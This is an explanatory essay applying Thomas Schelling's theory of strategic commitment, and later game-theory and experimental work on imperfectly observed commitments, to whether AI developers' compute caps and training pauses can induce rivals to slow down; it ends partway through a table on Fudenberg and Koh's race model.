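# Restricting Oneself to Move a Rival: Schelling's Burned Bridges and AI Developers' Compute Caps and Pauses

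## Schelling's argument and what it requires

In bargaining theory, a party makes a commitment when it removes one of its own options, or makes that option less attractive to itself, so that others can predict what it will do. Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, built much of his work on conflict around this idea. He argued that a party can sometimes force an opponent to change course by limiting its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who had counted on its retreat must reconsider. Schelling applied the argument to wage talks, tariff negotiations and nuclear deterrence. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) and wants its competitors to slow down might try the same tactic by publicly binding itself first and hoping that the others follow.

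The companies with most reason to consider it are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data, takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which developers measure in arithmetic operations or hours of work by specialised chips. A compute cap limits the compute a developer may use for a stated purpose, such as one training run or all of its research into new capabilities. In a pause commitment, a developer declares that it will stop or delay training or release, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Outsiders can only partly check either one. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are computing. Proposals for auditable caps try to narrow this gap.

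Restricting oneself moves a rival only if the rival believes the restriction and that belief gives it a reason to slow down, which depends on the rival's own interests. Even a rival that does slow down may have done so for reasons unrelated to the restriction. Schelling had most to say about belief, and his argument works so neatly there that the other two issues are easy to forget.

### The burned bridge

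In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he first had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice, before he wrote it up.

Schelling (1956) began *An Essay on Bargaining* with haggling over a price. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept much less. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, and both know it, so each can expect the other to concede a little more. The buyer can in effect fix his maximum price by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would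 not be bluffing if he refused it. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concluded that the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) described a scholar of class struggle and arms control who had always thought conflict and common interest were separable, and who learned from the book that they can be parts of one structure. Commitment depends on both. The buyer and the seller want different prices, but neither wants the sale to fall through, and the buyer's bet exploits the seller's wish to avoid that.

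Schelling discussed the burned bridge most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", describes a defender whose enemy thinks the defender will turn and run if the enemy keeps coming.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker stays put | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker advances, defender retreats | 3 | −2 |
| Attacker advances, the two fight | −4 | −5 |

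While the bridge stands, a defender facing an advance loses 2 by retreating and 5 by fighting, so it retreats. The attacker can work this out, and it advances because it gains 3 by advancing and nothing by staying put. If the defender burns the bridge, an advance can lead only to battle, in which the attacker would lose 4, so the attacker stays where it is. The defender's army is no stronger than before, but the defender ends with 0 instead of −2 because it can no longer make the retreat it would have chosen.

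Game theorists describe the change in terms of best replies. A party's best reply is the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do, and an equilibrium is a set of choices in which each party makes its best reply to the others. The attacker's best reply is to advance if the defender will run, and to hold still if the defender cannot run.

Schelling's driving example has the same structure. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other realises it, the other has to give way. Game theorists call this contest chicken. Each driver would most like to hold course while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. A successful commitment leaves the opponent with the "last clear chance" to avert a collision. Schelling borrowed this doctrine from accident law, where it assigns blame to whoever could still have prevented the accident after the other party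 no longer could.

Schelling's military example was the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War. About 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, sat deep inside Soviet-controlled territory and could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have pulled the United States into the war with no graceful way out, and Soviet leaders knew it. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, similarly committed himself by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that the move bound him to fight for the island, and very probably bound his American allies as well.

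These cases illustrate the logic, but they are weaker evidence that it worked. Soviet troops never crossed into West Berlin, but Schelling himself conceded that when a deterrent threat seems to succeed, no one can be sure that the threat was the reason. *Reason Divorced from Reality*, a 2006 critique, charged that he misrepresented how the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam had gone because he saw both through microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. This objection concerns his history and leaves the argument about the bridge intact, but it is a reason not to assume that real opponents think like the attacker in the table.

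### What has to be true for it to work

Small changes to the bridge example bring out what the tactic needs.

If the defender burns the bridge at night and the attacker doesn't notice, the attacker still expects a retreat, so it advances and both sides get the battle. The defender then loses 5 instead of the 2 it would have lost by retreating. On these numbers, it should burn the bridge only if it thinks the attacker is more than 60% likely to see the act and believe it, since a 40% chance of losing 5 is as bad as a certain loss of 2. The tactic can be weaker than this calculation suggests if the rival sees the act unclearly. In the 1956 essay, Schelling called the tactic a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can both see and understand it.

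A rival can receive a signal and still not understand it. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the Chinese government tried seriously to warn that it would fight, but American commanders kept extending their forces. Schelling could not tell whether the Americans had missed the message, misread it or disbelieved it. A developer that announces a cap in units it devised itself runs the same risk, because its competitors may read the announcement and still not know which models the cap rules out.

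The rival must also believe that the act is impossible to undo, or so hard to undo that the rival can rule it out for as long as the contest lasts. The rival does not need to be certain. If the attacker puts the chance that the defender is trapped at *p*, an advance is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 4*p* to the attacker, which falls below zero once *p* passes 3/7, or about 43%. This threshold rises with the value of a successful advance. If success were worth 12 instead of 3, the attacker would hold back only when *p* exceeded 75%. Doubts that would hardly matter in a small dispute can therefore defeat the tactic in a race whose winner expects to gain a great deal.

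Schelling recognized that commitments can be undone. The seller of the house can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Loopholes also weaken commitments. The Western powers had committed themselves firmly to the western sector of Berlin but only loosely to the city as a whole, and when the Wall went up in 1961 they chose the lenient interpretation of their obligations. Some governments have tried to rule out such escapes in advance. Schelling cited a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to keep resisting an invader and to treat any order to stop, even one in the government's own name, as false. A company's commitment similarly depends on who can reverse it. If the board that adopted a cap can drop it at the next meeting, competitors will see the cap as a plan rather than a binding commitment.

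Later theorists have treated commitment as a matter of degree. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, built a model on Schelling's essay in which both sides try to commit, as they usually do in life. The power to commit comes from the cost of conceding, and how firmly a player can commit depends on what the players have demanded. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, but the model also has equilibria in which agreement comes late.

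The rival must also not have bound itself already. If the attacker has sent troops it cannot recall, burning the bridge only makes the battle certain. In the 1956 essay, Schelling imagined two bargainers who deal by letter. An offer binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before receiving the other's letter, leaving both stuck with incompatible positions. AI developers order chips and data centres years ahead, and a rival that has already borrowed to pay for them may have little room to respond to anyone's restraint.

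Finally, the rival's belief that the defender cannot retreat has to change the rival's best reply. If the attacker were stronger and gained 1 from a battle instead of losing 4, it would advance anyway, because advancing would be its better choice whether the defender fought or retreated. Burning the bridge would then leave the defender worse off, even though the attacker saw the fire and understood that the defender could not retreat.

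### A bridge removes retreat, a cap removes advance

The burned bridge, the speeding car and the trapped garrison all remove the option of giving way, whereas a compute cap removes the option of pressing on. In the game of chicken, a developer that adopts an irrevocable cap resembles a driver who locks the steering wheel so that the car must turn off the road. The other driver sees this, believes it, and keeps going straight without worry, so greater credibility only makes matters worse for the driver who swerves.

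A race to build AI may not be a game of chicken, however, and the outcome depends on how the rival's best speed changes with one's own. Actions are strategic complements if, when one side does less, the other's best reply is also to do less, and strategic substitutes if its best reply is to do more. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms in 1985 in work on competition between firms. Their test is whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers what a competitor gains from being slightly more aggressive itself. If two firms sell the same good and choose how much to produce, a cut in output by one raises the price, and in the standard textbook case the other produces more, so their outputs are strategic substitutes. If the firms sell similar goods and compete on price, a firm that charges more usually gives its competitor room to charge more as well,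 so their prices are strategic complements.

The same arithmetic applies to the pace of AI development. Suppose a developer cuts its speed, *x*, from 8 to 4 in arbitrary units. The rival's best reply might be a speed of 2 + 0.5*x* if the two speeds are complements, or 8 − 0.5*x* if they are substitutes.

| Own speed | Rival's speed, complements | Rival's speed, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
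| 4 | 4 | 6 |

With complements, the cut lowers the rival's speed from 6 to 4. With substitutes, the same cut, equally visible and equally binding, raises it from 4 to 6. That increase offsets half of the developer's cut from 8 to 4, and the developer goes from leading by 4 to trailing by 2. Their combined speed still falls from 12 to 10, which might satisfy someone who cared only about the total, but not someone who wanted the rival to slow down.

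Either case could plausibly describe AI. A developer may be rushing mainly because it fears falling behind, and may be skipping tests it would rather run. It can run them once the pressure eases, so speeds are complements. Or it may see a slower competitor as a chance to win customers, hire researchers and perhaps secure a lasting lead, in which case speeds are substitutes. Rivals may differ, and the same rival may respond differently as the gap widens. For example, a firm that slows down when its pursuer slows a little may speed up when it sees a chance to finish alone. Schelling's account of credibility can't settle which case applies without evidence about the particular rival.

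Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, sorted commitments by the same logic and gave the results animal names. A teaching page, *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, illustrates them with a firm deciding whether to enter a market against Sony. A "top dog" commits to being tough by entering on a large scale, so that Sony turns soft and stays out. A "fat cat" enters with little capacity, so that Sony is not threatened and stays soft too. In the "lean and hungry" case, a commitment would make the firm soft and its rival tough, so the advice is not to commit.

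Burning the bridge is a top-dog commitment because it makes the army a tougher opponent. A compute cap makes the developer a softer competitor, so it can work only as a fat-cat commitment, against a rival that competes less aggressively when others do. If the rival would respond by competing more aggressively, the taxonomy implies that the developer should not adopt the cap, however well it could prove the cap to the rival.

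### Threats, promises and the power to resume

A developer whose rival would take advantage of its restraint can make its own speed depend on the rival's instead of committing to a fixed speed. This is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a stated way only if the other side does something, such as a promise to stop if the rival stops.

In the 1956 essay, Schelling divided such commitments into threats and promises. The threats that interested him commit one side to harming both if the other misbehaves. The side making the threat does not want to carry it out, either before or after the other misbehaves, and wants only to be believed. A promise is a commitment made to the other party, and a bargain needs one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat".

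Suppose two developers can each go fast or slow. If both go slow, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 1. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the slow one gets 0. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast, although both would prefer that both went slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and one of the games in Schelling's essay has the same structure. Now suppose the first developer commits to going slow by adopting an irrevocable and unconditional cap. The rival would get 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast, so it goes fast. The capped developer gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had without the cap.

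The developer could instead bind itself to slow if the rival slows and race if the rival races. The rival, choosing first, now gets 3 for slowing and 1 for racing, so it slows. The threat to race is credible without a binding commitment, because a developer facing a fast rival would rather have 1 than 0. The promise to slow is harder to make credible, because once the rival has slowed, the developer could get 4 by breaking its word, and the rival knows this. Schelling's remedy for this game was for one party to commit itself to abstain, after which the other can safely move first.

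An unconditional cap fully assures the rival that nobody will exploit its restraint, but it also gives up the threat to resume, which would have given the rival a reason to show restraint. The developer should instead commit irrevocably to a rule under which it halts but can resume if the rival does not respond.

Some developers would have trouble with the threat as well. Suppose a developer's leaders sincerely believe that an all-out race would be a catastrophe, so they value the outcome in which both go fast at −1 instead of 1. If their rival kept racing, they would rather go slow and lose, for a payoff of 0, than carry out their threat to resume. The threat is therefore less credible the more a company's staff fear the race. Schelling also described a game for this case, in which a player has to commit to doing the opposite of what it would otherwise do, whichever way the other side moves.

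### Restraint that lasts only if others match it

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) applied conditional restraint to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, suggesting that arms control might often come about without a treaty. One side would visibly hold back, and continue only as long as the other did something comparable. The main sanction was the expectation "that each will abstain only if the other does". The two governments were then observing an informal halt to nuclear tests with no rights of inspection, and their patrolling bombers seemed to keep to certain lines that nobody had negotiated. These arrangements did not require trust, and Schelling thought that open distrust on both sides might even help, because it let each see that the arrangement rested on the other's self-interest.

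Reciprocation in this sense means that the rival restrains itself because the first party did, not that both happen to slow down at once. The first party's conduct therefore has to convey what it is doing, why, and what it would accept as a match. Schelling concluded that tacit limits need to be simple and to follow lines that both sides can recognise, preferably all-or-nothing ones. He expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than one limited to particular yields and altitudes, since two governments acting separately would be unlikely to choose the same ones.

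By that reasoning, a complete pause in training is easier to reciprocate than a cap at some particular number of operations. The 1956 essay makes the same point about wages. A union can hardly stand firm at $2.07½ an hour unless the figure follows from a principle, such as a rise in the cost of living. A cap might be easier to hold if it also followed from a principle, such as allowing no training run larger than the largest already completed. Compute is still only a proxy for what the models can do, which is what worries people. Schelling accepted such proxies where the real object of a bargain is hard to observe, as when an employer pays a salesman by his sales because nobody can measure his effort.

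Schelling also recommended small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each will be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they divide the gift into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each payment adds to the value of continuing. A developer could similarly pause for a month at a time, renewing the pause each month. The method suits a contest in which no single month is decisive, but it would fail if a rival could cheat and win before the developer noticed.

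### Stopping a rival that is already moving

Schelling used "deterrence" for preventing an action and coined "compellence" for bringing one about, which he considered harder. The defender at the bridge was practising deterrence, because it wanted the attacker to stay where it was. A developer that wants its competitors to slow down is attempting compellence, because they would have to change what they are already doing. A defender can deter an advance by burning the bridge and waiting, but to drive an enemy back, Schelling wrote, it would have to set fire to the grass with the wind blowing towards the enemy.

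Compellence needs a deadline, or the other side can put off compliance indefinitely. It must also state how much compliance is enough, which is clear from "stop where you are" but not from "slow down". Finally, it needs a credible assurance that compliance will end the matter. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" gives his target a choice only if the target believes that he will not shoot otherwise. A developer must likewise assure its rival that it will not race ahead once the rival has stopped. A bare announcement of a pause meets none of these requirements. A pause that ends on a stated date unless named competitors have adopted a stated limit by then has at least a deadline and a specific demand.

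Schelling saw a drawback to such precision, which is that it makes compliance with a compellent demand look like submission. A government that never attacks can say it never meant to, but one that publicly reverses itself on widely known terms has visibly given in. He thought vague or private demands might therefore be easier to meet. A developer has to weigh this against the value of pre-registered terms, which are stated exactly and published in advance so that anyone can recognise a later breach or change. Wording clear enough to expose the developer's own backsliding will also expose a competitor's surrender. A competitor that does respond has a strong reason to say it had planned the decision anyway, which will make it hard for outsiders to tell why it acted.

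### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal does not always bind the government that sends it. In a 1997 article on how governments signal their intentions, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he backs down, typically by making a public pledge that voters will punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by paying at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, and he has spent that money whether or not he later fights.

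Sunk costs and tied hands can both persuade a rival, but in different ways. Sunk costs are evidence of a government's motive, since one that did not care would be unlikely to incur them, but they do not change its later choice. Tied hands do, as the burned bridge does. A developer that leaves its chips idle for six months has incurred a sunk cost. Its competitors may conclude that its leaders are sincere, but when the six months end, it has as much to gain from training as before. A developer that sells the chips, or signs a contract with a heavy penalty for training above the cap, has tied its hands.

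In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. Tying their hands also brings a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat too damaging must fight if the other side does not yield. A developer bound by an unconditional cap instead risks having to keep to the cap while a rival that has not yielded trains the next model.

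## When the rival sees the commitment only imperfectly

The defender at the bridge could tolerate some doubt about whether the attacker would notice the fire. Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees exactly what it did. In *Commitment and observability in games*, the economist Kyle Bagwell (1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second. He concluded that, unlike in the bridge example, even slight noise in what the second party sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

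### Why a little noise can do so much

Suppose a developer, the leader, has announced a compute cap. It can hold to the cap or secretly race. A rival, the follower, sees some evidence of what the leader did and then either slows or races. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds | 5, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Leader races | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

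The leader's payoffs come from Bagwell's example, which *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) sets out in full. Bagwell's follower loses when the leader commits, whereas the follower here gains from the leader's restraint. The equilibria are unchanged because the follower still gains or loses the same amount by switching its reply. This example assumes the favourable case, in which the follower's best reply to restraint is restraint.

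If the follower couldn't see the leader's choice at all, the leader would race, because racing raises its payoff by 1 whatever the follower does. The follower would expect this and race too, and each would get 4. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, it slows when the leader holds and races when the leader races, so the leader holds and gets 5.

Now suppose the evidence is wrong 10% of the time, so a leader that held sometimes appears to have raced, and vice versa. If the follower is sure that the leader will hold, it treats a "raced" signal as an error and slows anyway. The leader can predict this, so it races and gets 6 instead of 5, which makes the follower's belief wrong. If the follower is instead sure that the leader will race, it dismisses any "held" signal and races, and the leader's best reply is to race as well. Race/race is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither party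 randomises. The result is the same even if the evidence is wrong only once in a million times, because a follower that is already sure what the leader will do ignores the evidence.

Bagwell's result depends on the assumption that every signal can follow every action, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) explain in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. Suppose instead that inspectors miss some breaches but never raise a false alarm. A "raced" signal then proves that the leader raced, so even a follower that trusts the leader cannot dismiss it. A leader that races gets 4 if the inspectors catch it and 6 if they don't, so it prefers the certain 5 from holding as long as they catch more than half of all breaches. Inspectors who catch every breach but sometimes accuse an innocent developer are less useful here, because a follower that trusts the leader will dismiss every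 accusation as a false alarm.

### Keeping the follower unsure

Bagwell's critics objected that he had drawn his conclusion from equilibria in which neither party randomises. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has an equilibrium with randomisation, whose outcome is close to that under perfect observation when the noise is small.

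With a 10% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium holds 90% of the time. The follower always slows after a "held" signal and slows with probability 0.375 after a "raced" signal. In 100 plays, the leader holds 90 times, and 9 of these produce a false "raced" signal. It races 10 times, and 9 of these produce a true one, so a "raced" signal is equally likely to be true or false. By slowing, the follower gains 1 if the leader held and loses 1 if the leader raced, so after this signal it is indifferent between slowing and racing. After a "held" signal, the odds are 81 to 1 that the leader held, so the follower slows.

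A leader that holds faces a slow follower with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.9375, and gets 3 + 2 × 0.9375 = 4.875. A leader that races faces a slow follower with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4375, and gets 4 + 2 × 0.4375, which is also 4.875. Neither party can do better by changing its behaviour, and the leader loses only an eighth of the one point that commitment was worth when the follower saw it perfectly.

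For any error rate *e* up to 25%, the leader holds with probability 1 − *e*, and the follower slows after a "raced" signal with probability (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

| Error rate | Leader holds | Follower slows after "raced" | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.375 | 4.875 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 4.5 |
| Above 25% | Never | Never | 4 |

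The 25% limit comes from the leader's incentive to race. Racing always gives the leader 1 more, and a slow follower is worth 2 to it, so the leader will hold only if holding raises the chance of a slow follower by at least 50 percentage points. Holding raises that chance the most when the follower always acts on the signal, slowing if it shows the leader holding and racing if it shows the leader racing. The follower then slows with probability 1 − *e* if the leader holds and *e* if it races, and the difference falls below 50 points once *e* passes 25%. Turocy used a computer program to find every equilibrium of Bagwell's example and reached the same limit.

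A greater temptation lowers the limit on how often the evidence can be wrong. If secret racing gave the leader 1.8 more instead of 1, the limit would be 5%. Several poor sources together can be as reliable as one good one. If three independent reports are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority of them is wrong about 22% of the time, which is just low enough in the original example.

This reply to Bagwell has its own weaknesses. Race/race remains an equilibrium at every error rate, and at 10% there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader holds only 10% of the time and gets 4.125. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of why players would settle on the best of the three, but Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that when economists modelled players who learn or evolve, almost all the processes led to the outcome without commitment. The leader also has no reason to hold exactly 90% of the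 time, since it gets 4.875 whether it holds or races. It may be more natural to imagine many leaders, nine in ten of which hold, and a follower that doesn't know which kind it has met. But there are few frontier developers, so a rival would have to guess that proportion from a handful of cases.

AI development also involves more than two parties. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with many players and typical payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation always approximately survives when a little noise is added. If there are several such outcomes, the one that survives may not be the one the leaders wanted.

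### Doubt about the leader's motives

Randomising is unnecessary if the follower is unsure what kind of leader it faces. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) gives the leader private information about itself. When the noise is small, every equilibrium is then close to the outcome under perfect observation, except perhaps over a range in which different kinds of leader behave alike.

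The worked example shows why this helps. Suppose the follower believes that 20% of developers would race no matter what others did, while the rest have the payoffs in the table. If the ordinary developers hold, 100 leaders produce 26 "raced" signals, of which 18 are true and 8 are false, so the follower has good reason to race when it sees one. Only 2 of the 74 "held" signals are false, so the follower slows when it sees one of those. An ordinary leader facing this follower gets 4.8 on average by holding and 4.2 by racing, so it holds. With a 10% error rate, this works as long as the follower believes that between 10% and 90% of developers would always race.

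Moderate distrust therefore makes commitment more effective, because a distrustful rival pays attention to the evidence. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think this keeps commitment effective in most real situations. Bagwell's follower must be certain of what the leader will do before seeing any evidence, and people are seldom that certain of one another. This seems true of rival AI companies, whose executives have plenty of reasons to doubt each other's sincerity.

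### When looking costs something

Checking on a competitor takes money and staff even when the result is accurate. In 2004 Felix Várdy studied a follower that sees the leader's action perfectly if it pays a fee and sees nothing otherwise, and his findings matched the earlier ones. A follower that is sure what the leader will do won't pay to confirm it, however small the fee, so without randomising the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment keeps its full value when there is randomising and the fee is low enough.

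In the example, suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1. The leader can hold 90% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and slows whenever it hasn't looked. Looking gains the follower 1 in the 10% of cases in which the leader raced, which exactly offsets the reduction. The leader gets 5 by holding and an average of 5 by racing, which yields 4 or 6 with equal probability. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by more than 0.5, it is never worth doing, and both sides race.

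In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) found that this escape is unavailable when the parties can choose any level of effort instead of one of two actions. In the contests they studied, the leader always has a single best level of effort and will choose it. The follower can work out that level without looking, so looking is never worth even a small fee, and commitment has no value. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, they extended the finding to many standard models of competition in output and in price, but also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. A compute cap can be set at any number of operations, so it resembles these contests more than a complete pause does. This is another reason to prefer Schelling's all-or-nothing limits.

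It also matters whether the follower can pay to see the leader's effort or its result. Morgan and Várdy contrasted lobbying with the long jump. A rival may learn how much a pressure group has spent on a lobbying firm, but not how effective the spending was until the legislature votes. A long jumper sees how far the previous competitor jumped, which depends partly on luck. Because of that luck, even a follower who could predict the effort exactly would pay a small fee to see the result, and commitment keeps its full value if the fee is small enough. Similarly, a developer that thought it knew how much compute a competitor had used might not bother to check, but might still pay to find out how capable the resulting model was.

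More flexible monitoring can also restore the value of commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's move instead of choosing between perfect observation and none. When the leader was more likely to win, it benefited from committing and did even better than it would have under free, perfect observation.

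### What people did in the laboratory

The theory leaves several outcomes possible, and experiments can show which ones people reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, recruited 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin and divided them into three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The leaders' payoffs were those of the worked example on a different scale, in German marks, and the followers' incentives were in the same proportion, so the theoretical predictions derived above apply. The instructions never mentioned firms or commitment and labelled the choices "left" and "right".

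Each leader in the noisy groups wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds, each with a new partner. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with a 10% error rate. In the table, "commits" means the leader made the choice that corresponds to holding.

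| Error rate | Rounds | Leaders committing, first round | Leaders committing, last round | Leader committed and follower accommodated, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

Beginners facing 10% noise behaved much as Bagwell predicted, but with experience most leaders switched to committing. They learned that followers took the signal at face value, which made committing worthwhile. When the signal showed that the leader had committed, followers chose the hostile reply in only 16 of 212 cases. Oddly, commitment was more common with 1% noise than with none, and Huck and Müller suspected that students in the noiseless group were varying their choices out of boredom.

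The final rounds were statistically compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but groups of 11 or 20 leaders are too small to distinguish a 90% rate from, say, 80%. Both error rates were also far below 25%, so the experiment did not test the level at which commitment should fail. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and likewise found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

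In an experiment published in 2004, Morgan and Várdy tested whether commitment keeps its value when the rival must pay to see the leader's move. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary, it did when the cost was small, but not when the cost was large.

Leaders did less well in more complicated games. In *Noisy leadership* (2006), Güth, Müller and Spiegel studied followers who saw the leader's action either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their action, but the advantage was smaller than the theory predicts. In *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (2010), a survey of such experiments, Hildenbrand contrasted this game, where each player had 20 possible choices, with the two-choice games, where the prediction that favours the leader was nearly perfect. Real AI developers also have many more than two options.

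Hildenbrand also found that leaders came closer to the predicted advantage when firms competed on price than when they competed on output. In an experiment by Kübler and Müller with 120 students, the theory predicted that a leader would charge 6 instead of 4 and that the follower would then charge 5. When players changed partners each round, the median prices in the last five rounds matched the prediction. Price competition is closer to what a capped developer hopes for, since the leader competes less aggressively and the follower does the same. But the followers in this experiment saw the leader's price perfectly.

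### Removing the chance to cheat

Noise is dangerous when the leader could gain by secretly doing something else. The defender at the bridge has little to gain by secretly sparing it. If the attacker believes the bridge is gone and stays put, the defender gets 0 either way, unless it needs the bridge for something else. A capped developer has more to gain, because once its rival trusts the cap and slows down, the developer can get 6 by racing instead of 5 by holding.

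A developer can remove this temptation by giving up the means to race. If it keeps its chips and promises not to use them for large training runs, its rival has to keep checking what they are computing, and may discover a breach only after the developer has benefited from it. If it destroys or sells the chips, the rival needs to confirm only once that they are gone, and then watch for replacements or rented computing power. The developer would gain by faking a sale, so that first check still has to be convincing. A developer that has really sold its chips can let its rival inspect them in the buyer's data centre, which it could not do if it had kept them. If it refuses, the rival has good reason to think that no sale took place.

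## Two firms that each prefer to stop second

A developer that has sold its chips cannot quickly reverse that decision. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies a race in which every stop is final. The examples above assumed that the follower would rather slow down if the leader held back. In the model, that preference comes from a danger the two firms share. News of a stop is always true but may arrive late.

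Two equal firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped cannot start again, an assumption Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level of technology. It disappears once both have stopped, and each then keeps earning from what it has built. A firm that stops alone loses business to its rival and still faces the risk.

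Chief executives of AI companies have said they would pause if everyone else did. Two firms with that preference can still race until there is a disaster, because each would rather stop second.

### When each firm sees the other stop

Suppose each firm learns immediately when the other stops. For a firm racing alone, advancing a little further raises all its future profits by some proportion but also risks a disaster in which it would lose them all. The firm should continue while the proportional rate of gain exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives.

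For example, suppose advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, which could be a month or a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.5 after about 2.3 units. From then on, a lone racer would stop at once. If both firms are still racing at that point, either can cause a joint stop by stopping, because its rival will see that it is racing alone and stop too. Racing on would be worse for either firm than this joint stop even if its rival's technology stood still, and the rival would be advancing too. Both firms can work this out, so neither races past 2.3 units. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same backward reasoning covers any number of firms, because the last one racing would stop, so the last two would, and so on.

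The irreversible stop works like Schelling's burned bridge here, leaving the rival with the last clear chance to avoid a danger that is no longer worth risking. This works only once the danger is large enough. If a firm stopped after 1 unit, its rival would continue alone to 2.3, as it would have done anyway. Under other assumptions about profit, an early stop can make the rival stop sooner. If the firms compete for market share, and shares respond sharply to technology, a firm that is already well ahead has little left to gain and stops sooner.

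### When the news comes late

Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive after a random lag. A firm that hears its rival has stopped can be sure of it, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

The main example has a constant hazard of 1, so disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the firm discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. If news were instant, both firms would stop immediately. The following values are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time.

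- If both firms race forever, profits grow at 0.25 while discounting and disaster together eat them away at 1.1. The race is worth 1/(1.1 − 0.25), or about 1.18.
- If one firm stops and the other never learns of it, the stopped firm's profits shrink at 0.25 under the same danger. Its stop is worth 1/(1.1 + 0.25), or about 0.74.
- If both stop together, profits stay level and the danger is gone, so only discounting remains. The joint stop is worth 1/0.1, or 10.

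A firm that stops first starts out in the second situation and moves to the third if its rival hears the news before a disaster occurs. The table shows the value of stopping first for different average lags. The last column gives the value to a firm whose rival has just stopped, if the firm races until it hears the news and then stops too.

| Average lag | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
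| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

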